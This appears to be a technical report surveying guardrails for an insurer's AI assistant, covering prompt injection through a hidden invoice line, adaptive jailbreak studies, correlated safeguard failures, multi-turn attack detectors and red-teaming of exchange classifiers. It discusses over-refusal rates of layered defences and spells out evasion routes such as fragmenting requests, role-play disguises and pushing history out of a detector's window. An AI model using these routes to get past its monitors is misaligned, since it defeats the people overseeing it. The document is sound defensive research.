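If everything fails open, an attacker may be able to get past a filter by making it fail, for example by uploading a document so long that the filter runs out of time. A busy team will still be tempted to let everything fail open, because failing closed annoys customers.

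### Permissions on tools and data

The hidden line in the invoice got past the filters and the model, but the permission check kept it from doing harm. The filters and the model have to interpret language, so an attacker can keep rewording a text until they misinterpret it. The permission check doesn't interpret language and applies the same rule however persuasive the invoice is.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe the underlying danger as a *confused deputy*. The customer gives the assistant authority to act, and the assistant then reads text written by an attacker, which leads it to use that authority for the attacker's purpose. Their rule is that "untrusted natural language should not directly authorize external actions." The model may propose an action, but ordinary software decides whether to carry it out.

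The insurer applies this rule to data first. Its server, not the model, adds the customer's identity to every database query, so each query covers only the logged-in customer's records. If an attacker gets the model to look up a neighbour's policy, the database returns nothing. The claim tool is similarly narrow. It accepts a policy number, a date and a type of loss from a fixed list. It has no field for a bank account, so an attacker can't use it to redirect a payment.

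Limiting what the assistant can do can greatly reduce losses. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gains full control of the model in one conversation out of 10,000, or 100 of the million conversations it handles each month. If the assistant can only create one draft claim per conversation, which the customer must then confirm, the insurer gets up to 100 stray drafts a month. If it could instead approve one payment of up to $2,000 per conversation, those failures could cost the insurer up to $200,000 a month.

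Dewangan and Msahli (2026) take the separation further in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*. The last check in their design receives only the type of action, a risk score and the name of the tool. It never receives the user's words or any document, so an attacker can't send it instructions.

Permissions don't help when the text itself is harmful, or when the attacker is a customer doing only what they are authorized to do. For example, a policyholder who wants to report a burglary that never happened is entitled to open a claim. The insurer needs the text layers for these cases, so it matters how well they withstand repeated attempts to get past them.

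### One try and ten tries

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji of the University of New Brunswick tested this in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). They used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark HarmBench. They first sent each defended model one prewritten prompt per behaviour. They then used another language model, Mistral-7B, as an *adaptive attacker*, one that can change its attempt after a failure and try again. It wrote its own prompt, read the reply, and revised the prompt up to ten times, stopping at the first success. The same classifier judged the replies in both tests.

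The layered defence from Bayoumi and colleagues applies spotlighting and a self-reminder to every request. The model then rereads its own reply without the conversation that led to it. If it judges the reply harmful, the user gets a refusal instead. To measure false refusals, the researchers used 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten tries | False refusals, Qwen | False refusals, Llama |
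|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate in all four tests, but giving the attacker ten tries raised that rate from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama. An operator who had run only the fixed prompts on Qwen would have expected about 29 of the 300 behaviours to get through, but an attacker with ten tries could obtain 135. Ten is a small number of tries, so a more determined attacker would probably do better. The result fits earlier findings in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), where adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90%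 of the time.

Fixed prompts also gave a misleading comparison between defences. On Llama, fixed attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against spotlighting and 8.0% against the self-reminder, a difference of only three behaviours out of 300. When attackers had ten tries, they beat spotlighting almost twice as often as the self-reminder, at 31.3% against 16.3%. An operator who had seen only the fixed results would have thought the two about equal. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating text as data more easily than out of a plain safety rule. That can't fully explain the gap, because it would also apply to Qwen, where the two defences performed about equally well.

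The self-reminder had an advantage on Llama, but it refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts, while spotlighting refused 13.6%. The layered defence raised false refusals by 10 points on Qwen and almost 18 on Llama. These prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, so ordinary insurance questions would produce far fewer false refusals, but a burglary victim's questions might closely resemble the test prompts.

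On Llama, the layered defence's lead over the self-reminder alone (11.7% against 16.3%) could be due to chance. An insurer running Llama might reasonably use only the self-reminder, which provides most of the protection and refuses slightly fewer honest customers.

### More attempts or better ones

The attack tests on bare models did not show whether attackers gain more from making extra attempts or from learning from earlier ones. To separate the two, Bayoumi and colleagues ran a control on 100 behaviours in which they hid Qwen's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed.

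Fixed prompts succeeded on 11 of the 100 behaviours against the layered defence. The attacker that couldn't read the replies succeeded on 41, and the one that could read them succeeded on 48, so repetition accounts for 30 of the 37 extra successes. With no defence, the figures were 33, 70 and 72. The gains from reading replies were small enough to be chance both with and without the defence.

This makes the rate limit more useful to the insurer and vague refusals less useful. If attackers learn little from a refusal, the insurer gains little by hiding the reason from honest customers. The insurer can also enforce a limit on attempts better than the operator of a public chatbot can, because its users need a policy to log in and can't easily open a new account for every ten tries.

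Repeated tries succeeded less often than they would have if each try were independent. A 9.7% chance per try would give 64% after ten independent tries, but the observed rate was 45.0%. On Llama, the predicted rate was 34% and the observed rate was 11.7%. Some behaviours are much harder to obtain than others, and repeated tries don't help much with the harder ones.

The control covered only one model and 100 behaviours, with a fairly small model as the attacker. It also didn't test slow escalation, because each attempt started a new conversation with the defended model. An attacker who builds up a misleading context over ten messages may still gain a lot from reading the replies.

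### A gate that let attacks through

Hardening every request also leads to more refusals for honest customers. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to avoid this with a *risk gate*, a classifier that scored each prompt so that the defences applied only to risky ones. The gate classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those went to the model with no protection. They accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design. On Qwen, the gated version let through 26.3% of fixed attacks, compared with 20.3% for spotlighting applied to every prompt.

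They abandoned the gate because any request it cleared skipped the defences behind it. The insurer could make the same mistake by sending only conversations flagged as suspicious to its output check. A lightweight filter can safely add scrutiny to the requests it flags, but the requests it clears should still go through the other layers.

### Why layers are worth less than their product

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The argument for layers usually rests on multiplying their miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. Dewangan and Msahli use the same calculation for their own system but warn that it is optimistic, because an input disguised well enough to get past one layer may also weaken the next.

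For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that both fail on the same input:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together. When it is positive, simple multiplication leaves out the second term.

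In the ten-try results on Qwen, attackers beat spotlighting on 56.7% of behaviours and the self-reminder on 60.3%. If the failures were independent, attackers would beat both defences on about 34% of behaviours ($0.567 \times 0.603$). Bayoumi and colleagues report that attackers also beat the self-reminder on 73% of the behaviours where they beat spotlighting, which gives about 41% ($0.73 \times 0.567$). This implies a rough correlation of 0.3 between the two defences' failures.

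That 41% isn't the expected success rate against both defences together, because the attacker wrote separate prompts for each one, and a prompt that gets past spotlighting may not get past the self-reminder. Even so, multiplying or overlapping separate results can make a combination look stronger than it is. Attackers beat the layered defence, which contained both methods plus a check on the reply, on 45.0% of behaviours.

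The overlap alone doesn't prove that the two defences share a weakness. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that they do, because both rely on the model obeying an added instruction, but some behaviours may be easier to obtain whatever the defence. With no defence, the attacker failed on about a quarter of behaviours. If the attacker could never obtain those, and the two defences failed independently on the rest, the overlap would be 46% ($0.567 \times 0.603 / 0.743$), more than the 41% observed.

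Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this possibility by attacking an older open-weight model, Vicuna-7B, behind seven different safeguards and three times with no safeguard. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded on many of the same behaviours each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above this average.

They then attacked complete combinations. None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger member alone. A stack of six safeguards let through 57% of behaviours, which was better than the 65% for its best member but worse than the 47% predicted from the separate results. One guard model provided nearly all the protection. By itself it cut attack success from 74% to 3%, though 19% of attacks succeeded with a different kind of attacker.

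The extra layers caused many more refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless prompts designed to look harmful, the bare model refused 8, the guard model 26, and the full seven-layer stack 83. The stack refused 23 prompts that none of its layers refused individually, because some safeguards changed the text that others then judged. An insurer that tested each layer separately would miss these 23 refusals.

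### Checking the reply as well as the request

The benefit of adding a different kind of layer is clearer in Bayoumi and colleagues' fixed-prompt results. On Qwen, spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks. Adding the self-reminder lowered this only to 18.3%, and adding the check on the reply lowered it to 9.7%. On Llama, the reply check lowered the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%. The researchers didn't break down the ten-try results by layer in this way, so the reply check's share of the protection there is unknown.

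The reply check has two advantages over another input defence. It works in a separate context that contains only the reply, so the attacker's role-play and false premises aren't there to mislead it. It also looks for the harmful content. A fraudster can disguise a request for help with a staged burglary in many ways, but a useful answer has to describe how to stage one. The fraudster can still ask for the answer in code or as a story, hoping the check won't detect it.

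The check also caused relatively few of the false refusals of harmless prompts, 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. The input hardening caused the rest. A reply check without the hardening may therefore be worth trying, though Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test it.

In their design, the model reviews its own work, so the insurer doesn't have to run a second model. But if the model lacks information about why a piece of advice is dangerous, it will probably fail to flag that advice on review. Reviewing in a fresh context removes the attacker's arguments but not the model's own gaps in knowledge and judgement. Judging by the fixed-prompt rates, the review seems to have caught about 26 of Qwen's 55 harmful replies and 6 of Llama's 18, so each model approved more than half of the harmful text it had written.

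Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that the layered defence held up better on Llama because of differences in self-review. These figures don't support that, since Llama caught a smaller share of its own harmful replies, although 18 is a small sample. Llama also resisted ten tries fairly well with the self-reminder alone, so its response to the reminder may explain more of the difference.

Having a different model review the replies may help less than expected, because different models can miss the same dangerous actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) gave 560 dangerous actions proposed by AI agents to several AI judges and to a set of fixed rules. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

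When a judge was paired with the fixed rules, their misses were much closer to independent. The rules missed 13.4% and the judge missed 10.5%, so if the misses were independent, both would miss 1.4%. In fact, both missed 1.3%. The rules failed for different reasons from the judges because they matched patterns in the text without interpreting its meaning. But the rules only worked on the kinds of action they were written for, and they missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions they didn't cover. No attacker in this study adapted to either kind of check, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

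The insurer is well placed to write rules that fit its assistant, which has only a few tools, each with a few fields. It can use those rules to check actions, a separate model to check replies, and the ten-try attack to test the whole system. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per behaviour on one consumer graphics card, so testing a setup of similar size on 300 behaviours would take about 20 hours.

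## Guardrails that judge the whole conversation

Most of the layers around the insurer's assistant examine one message or reply at a time. A *per-message filter*, which judges each message without considering earlier ones, can therefore miss a multi-turn attack, such as a fraudster gradually asking about staging a burglary.

### When every message passes

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this failure Conversational Risk Accumulation. They treat a conversation as a series of turns, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of turn $i$ on its own, and let $G(t_i \mid S_{1\ldots i-1})$ be a score for the same turn that takes the earlier turns into account. The failure occurs in a harmful conversation when

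$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1\ldots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold for a single turn and $\theta$ is the threshold for the conversation. A function that gave every conversation the top score would meet the second condition, so the definition is useful only if $G$ also stays below $\theta$ in ordinary conversations, which is the hardest part to achieve.

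In the invented exchange below, the per-message filter blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more. The last column keeps a running total $R_t$, which adds each message's score and subtracts 0.10 so that ordinary questions don't build up:

$$R_t = \max(0,\; R_{t-1} + g_t - 0.10)$$

| Message | What the customer asks about | Score alone | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the policy covers burglary | 0.02 | 0.00 |
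| 2 | How long a burglary claim takes | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | What an adjuster looks at after a break-in | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Which signs of forced entry matter most | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | What makes an adjuster doubt a claim | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 6 | The same again, now for a crime novel | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Whether photos can replace missing receipts | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | A checklist for the room before calling the police | 0.40 | 1.05 |

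The filter passes all eight messages. If the insurer sets the alarm for the running total at 0.70, it goes off at the seventh message, just before the customer asks for the checklist. But the insurer would also flag the conversation of a real burglary victim whose eight messages each scored 0.19, because the running total would finish at 0.72.

### Four ways to use the history

The insurer can choose among four designs, which differ in how much of the conversation they read and what they keep between messages.

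| Design | What it reads at message eight | What the insurer keeps | How an attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-message filter | That message | Nothing | Spread the request over several messages |
| Guard model on the transcript | All eight messages and the replies | The transcript | Bury the request in a long conversation |
| Running score | That message and the score so far | A few numbers | Keep the wording innocent |
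| Trained sequence model | That message and a summary of the earlier ones | A list of numbers | Use a method missing from the training data |

The obvious running score is an average that gives later messages more weight, but no average can exceed its highest value. If every message scores below the threshold, so does the average, however long the attack goes on. For the burglary exchange, with weights rising evenly from 1 to 2, it comes to 0.24. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves this and proposes a score that starts from the worst message and adds to it:

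$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,(c-1) + \text{bonuses}$$

Corll's formula scores a conversation of $n$ messages, of which $m$ match a list of suspicious phrases, and those phrases fall into $c$ categories. The score is capped at 1, and the system blocks at 0.7. Suppose four messages each try to put the model into "developer mode" and score 0.5 apiece. Their average is 0.5, which passes, but Corll's formula gives 0.95, which is blocked.

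In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. That result overstates how well it detects attacks, because Corll assembled nearly all of them from sentences that fell into the detector's own categories. It caught none of the attacks in two outside collections, where attackers used innocent language throughout. The formula would probably give the burglary exchange a score of zero. It also adds a bonus of 0.7 for four long, nearly identical messages in a row, which is enough to block an honest customer who keeps resending a question the assistant has misunderstood.

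A guard model can classify text by its meaning instead of matching phrases. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sorts prompts and replies into risk categories. Later versions were trained partly on multi-turn conversations, according to *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024). Alibaba's equivalent, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels text as safe, unsafe, or *controversial* when the judgment depends on context or policy.

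Such a model may not use the whole transcript well even when it is given it. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, tested four language models as guards on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, with either the full history or only the last five turns. None of the four had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, when given the full history. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 with five turns and 0.42 with the full history. Albrethsen and colleagues think that a long harmless opening dilutes the evidence. The instructions may also contribute, since the prompt template that She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used for Llama Guard in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* includes the conversation but has an instruction to judge only the last message.

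Albrethsen and colleagues' own detector is a sequence model. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an *embedding*, and a small recurrent network combines the embedding $e_t$ with its summary of the conversation so far:

$$h_t = \text{RNN}(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

The summary $h_t$ always has 2,048 numbers, however long the conversation, and each update takes about 19 milliseconds. A classifier takes both the summary and the latest message as input, so it can also catch a blatant request without any build-up. The detector caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its flags were correct, which means about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations. The best other system caught 61%. The comparison somewhat favours the new detector because it was trained on other examples from three of the collections used in the test.

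### Drift, disclosures and falling refusals

Mishra and colleagues break the history down into three signals that a person can inspect. The first is drift from the opening topic. If $\mathbf{e}_0$ is the embedding of the user's original purpose and $\mathbf{e}_t$ that of the conversation at turn $t$, then

$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_0, \mathbf{e}_t)$$

This is zero when the two point in the same direction, about 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposed.

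The second signal measures what the assistant has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Every type of entity has a list of details, such as a person's employer, location and contact information, and each detail has a weight from 0.05 (public) to 0.35 (restricted). For entity $k$, $w_k$ is the total weight of the details disclosed so far and $a_k$ is the share of the list they cover:

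$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}$$

Squaring the share makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts. The value of $a_k^2$ is 0.25 when the assistant has revealed three of six details about a neighbour, and 1 when it has revealed all six.

The third signal looks for falling refusals. A program marks each reply as a refusal or not, fits a straight line to the most recent ones (six turns by default) and reverses the sign of its slope, so that $S_3(t)$ is positive when the model is refusing less often. Mishra and colleagues then scale the signals and combine them with default weights:

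$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\tilde S_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\tilde S_3(t)$$

Here $\tilde S_1$ is half of $S_1$, and $\tilde S_3$ maps the slope to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no change. The suggested warning threshold is 0.45.

The burglary exchange would probably not reach that level. It stays on one subject, so $\tilde S_1$ might be 0.2. The assistant reveals nothing about any person, so $S_2$ is 0. If refusals fall and $\tilde S_3$ is 0.7, the total is 0.21. Even a jump to an unrelated subject combined with the steepest possible fall in refusals would give only 0.375. At the default weights, the warning practically requires disclosures, which suits an assistant with access to personnel files better than one that might coach a fraudster. However, Mishra and colleagues advise putting more weight on refusals for customer-facing assistants.

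### How well the signals worked

To test the score, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations. Half were attacks, each paired with a harmless conversation on a similar topic. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The hand-weighted score averaged 0.598, and 0.523 on a larger set with reworded text and five kinds of attack. On the larger set, it scored 0.94 on requests split into fragments and 1.00 on gradual pressure to comply, but did worse than chance on the other three kinds. It did poorly on attacks that gathered facts about a person partly because the harmless conversations discussed figures such as Marie Curie, and so contained many names for the disclosure signal to count. The refusal signal was also unreliable, as its keyword list agreed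 with Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 snippets.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, on the three signals and a few other measurements, such as the length of each reply. It scored 0.993 on the original conversations but 0.829 after another model reworded them, so some of its success came from recognising stock phrases. They then tested the network, which had been trained only on generated text, on 972 conversations written by people, 750 of which were attacks.

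| Detector | AUROC | Harmless conversations flagged when it catches 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-weighted score | 0.063 | 98.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.695 | 100% |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.997 | 100% |

The two figures for Qwen3Guard can't both be right. If a detector has to flag every harmless conversation to catch 90% of attacks, at least a tenth of the attacks score no higher than the lowest-scoring harmless conversation, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.95. The program probably chose the threshold badly, so the insurer would have to measure Qwen3Guard's false alarms itself.

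CRA-Net's threshold, which was chosen on generated conversations, was also too high for human attacks. It caught only 20.7% of them, with false alarms on 1.8% of harmless conversations, even though CRA-Net scored most of the attacks higher than the harmless conversations.

The high scores also depend on where the conversations came from. The attacks were from CoSafe, a research collection, and the harmless conversations were from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared. A detector could do well partly by telling the two collections apart, and few people in ordinary shared chats ask the kind of questions a burglary victim would. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test, which drew on several collections and had a median of seven turns per attack, a larger version of Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of attacks. Neither test resembles insurance conversations closely enough for the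 insurer to rely on its figures.

CRA-Net performed worst on kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four kinds of attack and tested it on the fifth, the average AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.65, depending on the version. When the missing kind was fragmented requests, such as the burglary exchange, it scored between 0.26 and 0.46, worse than guessing. An insurer that trains such a model therefore needs examples of every method it hopes to catch, and should expect weak protection against new ones.

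### A dataset that counting could solve

An earlier test on 1,800 conversations from CoSafe gave the hand-weighted score a misleadingly high AUROC of 0.9999. A program that only counted turns would score 1.0, because all 750 gradual attacks had three user turns and the other 1,050 conversations had one. The single-turn conversations also included many direct attacks, so they weren't all harmless.

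Mishra and colleagues found the flaw and compared the 750 attacks with 132 harmless ShareGPT conversations that also had three user turns. The hand-weighted score fell to 0.083, meaning that a harmless conversation outscored an attack about 92% of the time. People chatting with an assistant often change the subject, while attackers tend to stick to one, so the drift signal was higher for harmless conversations than for attacks.

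Before trusting any conversation detector, the insurer should compare it with trivial rules, such as counting messages or words. If one of those rules does about as well, the detector's test results are little evidence of whether it can recognise an attack.

### Long conversations

Reading a long transcript takes a lot of computation because a language model typically compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 turns of 256 tokens each. If the model reads them as a single text of 6,144 tokens, it makes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. If it reads each turn separately, it makes about 1.6 million per layer for all 24 turns.

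A detector built at the security company Zscaler reads each turn separately and produces a short summary of it. A second, smaller model then compares the summaries and can look back at individual words in any turn. On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the researchers used as a judge, caught 78.3% of jailbreaks and flagged 5.8% of harmless conversations. Averaging the summaries instead of comparing them lowered the share of jailbreaks caught to 75.6%, so the detector's performance depended heavily on the comparison between turns.

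The training data probably helped reduce false alarms, because Hu and colleagues included harmless conversations that run long or grow steadily more detailed, as attacks do. The insurer could do the same with its records of real burglary claims, in which honest customers ask about adjusters, evidence and receipts.

The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each. Each message and each reply counts as a turn, so an attacker can push everything earlier out of the detector's input by adding twelve harmless exchanges. Most uploaded policy documents would also exceed the 256-token limit. The test conversations were fixed in advance, so nobody in the study was trying to exploit these limits.

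### Reasoning about intent before each reply

The assistant's own model can also be trained to review the conversation before it answers. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment in four parts:

1. It lists signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as claims of authority, gradual escalation or splitting up a task.
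2. It makes the best case that the user means well and the best case that the user is an attacker, and rates each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers within limits at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

Strictly speaking, this is safety training rather than a guardrail, because it changes the model's weights. The insurer would have to sign the new files and repeat its attack tests.

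Miah and colleagues ran seven automated multi-turn attacks against the trained model, each with 120 harmful goals. On average, 14.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 55.1% when Llama Guard 3 screened the conversation. The two methods absent from the training data succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. This is much better than CRA-Net's result on unfamiliar attacks, although the two studies measured different things. The same training lowered the average success rate against a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

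The reasoning seemed to follow the conversation. During attacks, the model reported signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while the rate stayed near zero in harmless conversations. It also fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, about the same as the original model, compared with 53.1% for STAIR, the next most effective defence in the test. But those harmless prompts were single messages, so they don't show how the model would treat a burglary victim who asks eight anxious questions in a row.

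The assessment averaged 251 tokens in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary customer would wait about two and a half seconds for the answer to begin. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the format could try to manipulate the assessment or choose tactics outside the list of eleven. None of the seven attacks was designed to do that.

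### Permissions, rules, documents and past actions

The user's role is also relevant context. The insurer's trainee adjusters have good reason to ask what makes a claim suspicious, while the same question from a customer who bought a policy last week may need closer checking. The insurer could allow messages that Qwen3Guard labels *controversial* when they come from staff, and send those from customers for a stricter check. The system has to take the role from the login record, since anyone can type "I'm an adjuster".

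The application's own rules matter too. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to let operators change its categories, so the insurer could add one for coaching a false claim. In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) automated writing such rules. Their system starts with 100 labelled conversations, drafts rules, tests them in simulated dialogues and keeps an edit only if the F1 score doesn't fall. It began with 23 rules and ended with six. On 652 new conversations it scored 91%, against 87% for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and 66% for Llama Guard 3-8B, which missed half of the harmful ones.

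Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because Lattice had learned from examples labelled by the dataset's own standards. That disadvantage is also a reason to write local rules, since a general guard model can't apply an insurer's definition of harm until someone supplies it. However, the conversations tested social conduct rather than jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that such rules would withstand attacks.

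More context can also make a guardrail less accurate. She et al. gave five guard models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed the verdict on the request in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of requests, nearly always from right to wrong, so about one harmful request in five went from caught to missed. A single passage caused most of this effect. Asking the models to reason harder, or telling them about the added context, helped only a little.

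The insurer's assistant adds policy documents to its prompts all the time, so this problem affects it directly. It would be sensible to run one check that covers the customer's messages and the assistant's replies without the documents, and another that searches the documents for hidden instructions. The first check can't detect whether a reply reveals something confidential from a document, so the insurer still needs its fixed rules about policy numbers and customer identity.

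Past tool calls can reveal a pattern that isn't apparent from the messages alone. Suppose a customer drafts a claim for a theft on 3 March, cancels it, and drafts another for 28 February, the last day of cover. The permission check allows both drafts, and neither message sounds suspicious, but together they suggest that the customer is changing the date to fit the policy. Mishra and colleagues propose treating tool calls as part of the conversation and watching for trends, such as access to a growing range of records, but they haven't tested the idea. Albrethsen and colleagues found that some false alarms came from harmless conversations involving tool calls, possibly because technical instructions resemble injected code. For an assistant with so few tools, a fixed rule would be simpler, and it could send two drafts with different dates for the same loss to a claims handler.

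### What it costs to remember

If a guard model rereads the whole transcript after every message, it reads 36 messages, counting repeats, in an eight-message conversation and 210 in a 20-message one. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to compress the conversation to about 5% of its length before the guard model reads it.

A small sequence model can still be slow to use if its input signals take long to calculate. CRA-Net itself takes 0.2 milliseconds for a conversation of eight turns, but calculating the three signals takes another 73 milliseconds per turn. In the same set of timings, Llama Guard 3-1B processed the whole transcript in 84 milliseconds. In a conversation of 128 turns, the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the program recalculated them from the beginning each time. Storing intermediate results would avoid much of that recalculation.

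The guardrail also has to store data about the customer. A running total is only a number, but a transcript may contain an address, an injury or a list of valuables. The disclosure signal requires a record of which facts the assistant has revealed about which people, which is less sensitive than a transcript but would still be worth stealing. The insurer can delete these records when the conversation ends and keep only the log it already needs for investigations.

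Innocent changes of topic are a bigger problem for the insurer than for a narrower service. A customer may report a burglary, ask about car insurance and then update an address, which is a lot of drift if measured from the first message. The insurer could instead measure the distance from the subjects the assistant is meant to handle, so that moving between them doesn't raise the score. It can also respond gently to a high score. Mishra and colleagues suggest asking what the user is trying to do, then adding confirmations or stricter limits, and ending the conversation only if the risk persists. The insurer's first step could be to switch off the claim tool, as it does when the input filter fails.

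None of these designs can take earlier conversations into account unless the insurer carries information over from them. If the fraudster sends the first six messages on Monday and the last two on Thursday, the running total ends at 0.60 on Monday and 0.45 on Thursday, and never reaches 0.70. Carrying the total forward would catch this, but an honest customer with an open burglary claim may come back a dozen times and could also build up a high total, so the insurer needs to study how people use the service when deciding how to link conversations and accounts.

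## Checking each reply while it is being written

Most of the conversation detectors in the previous section run when a customer's message arrives. If they miss the fraudster's request for a checklist, the assistant starts writing the checklist, and the insurer has one more chance to stop it. Checking the reply only after it is finished keeps the customer waiting, and a filter that checks the reply without the question can miss some harmful replies.

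### The reply beside its prompt

Suppose the fraudster persuades the assistant to discuss a staged burglary as if it were a party game. The assistant replies with cheerful advice about moving furniture and hiding valuables. A filter that checks only this reply will probably let it through, even though the fraudster's messages make it obvious that the advice is coaching for a false insurance claim.

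Anthropic found this weakness in its own older filters, a pair of classifiers that judged prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past them. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and has the model put them together. In the other, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that only a reader who has seen the prompt can understand it. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the last two figures suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

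Anthropic's remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates a reply together with the prompt that produced it. It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and the reply so far after each new batch of tokens. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. The classifier stores its computations for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text with every batch.

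To check replies as they were being written, Cunningham and colleagues took a classifier trained to judge prompts and ran it on the whole exchange. It worked well enough that they left it unchanged.

Unlike the self-review that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, an exchange classifier reads the attacker's role-play, which could mislead it. An operator could run both checks, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, though they tested the exchange classifier on its own.

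### Thirteen weaknesses against two

Anthropic compared the designs by having red-teamers look for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a serious weakness if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as the answer from a model without safeguards. The table includes two later systems, which added the cascade and the probe described below.

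| System | Model it guarded | Serious weaknesses | Red-team queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

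Per query, red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier about half as often as in the older design. But these are small counts. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in that comparison, so if the two designs were equally strong, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 weaknesses. The chance of two or fewer is

$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^k\, 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

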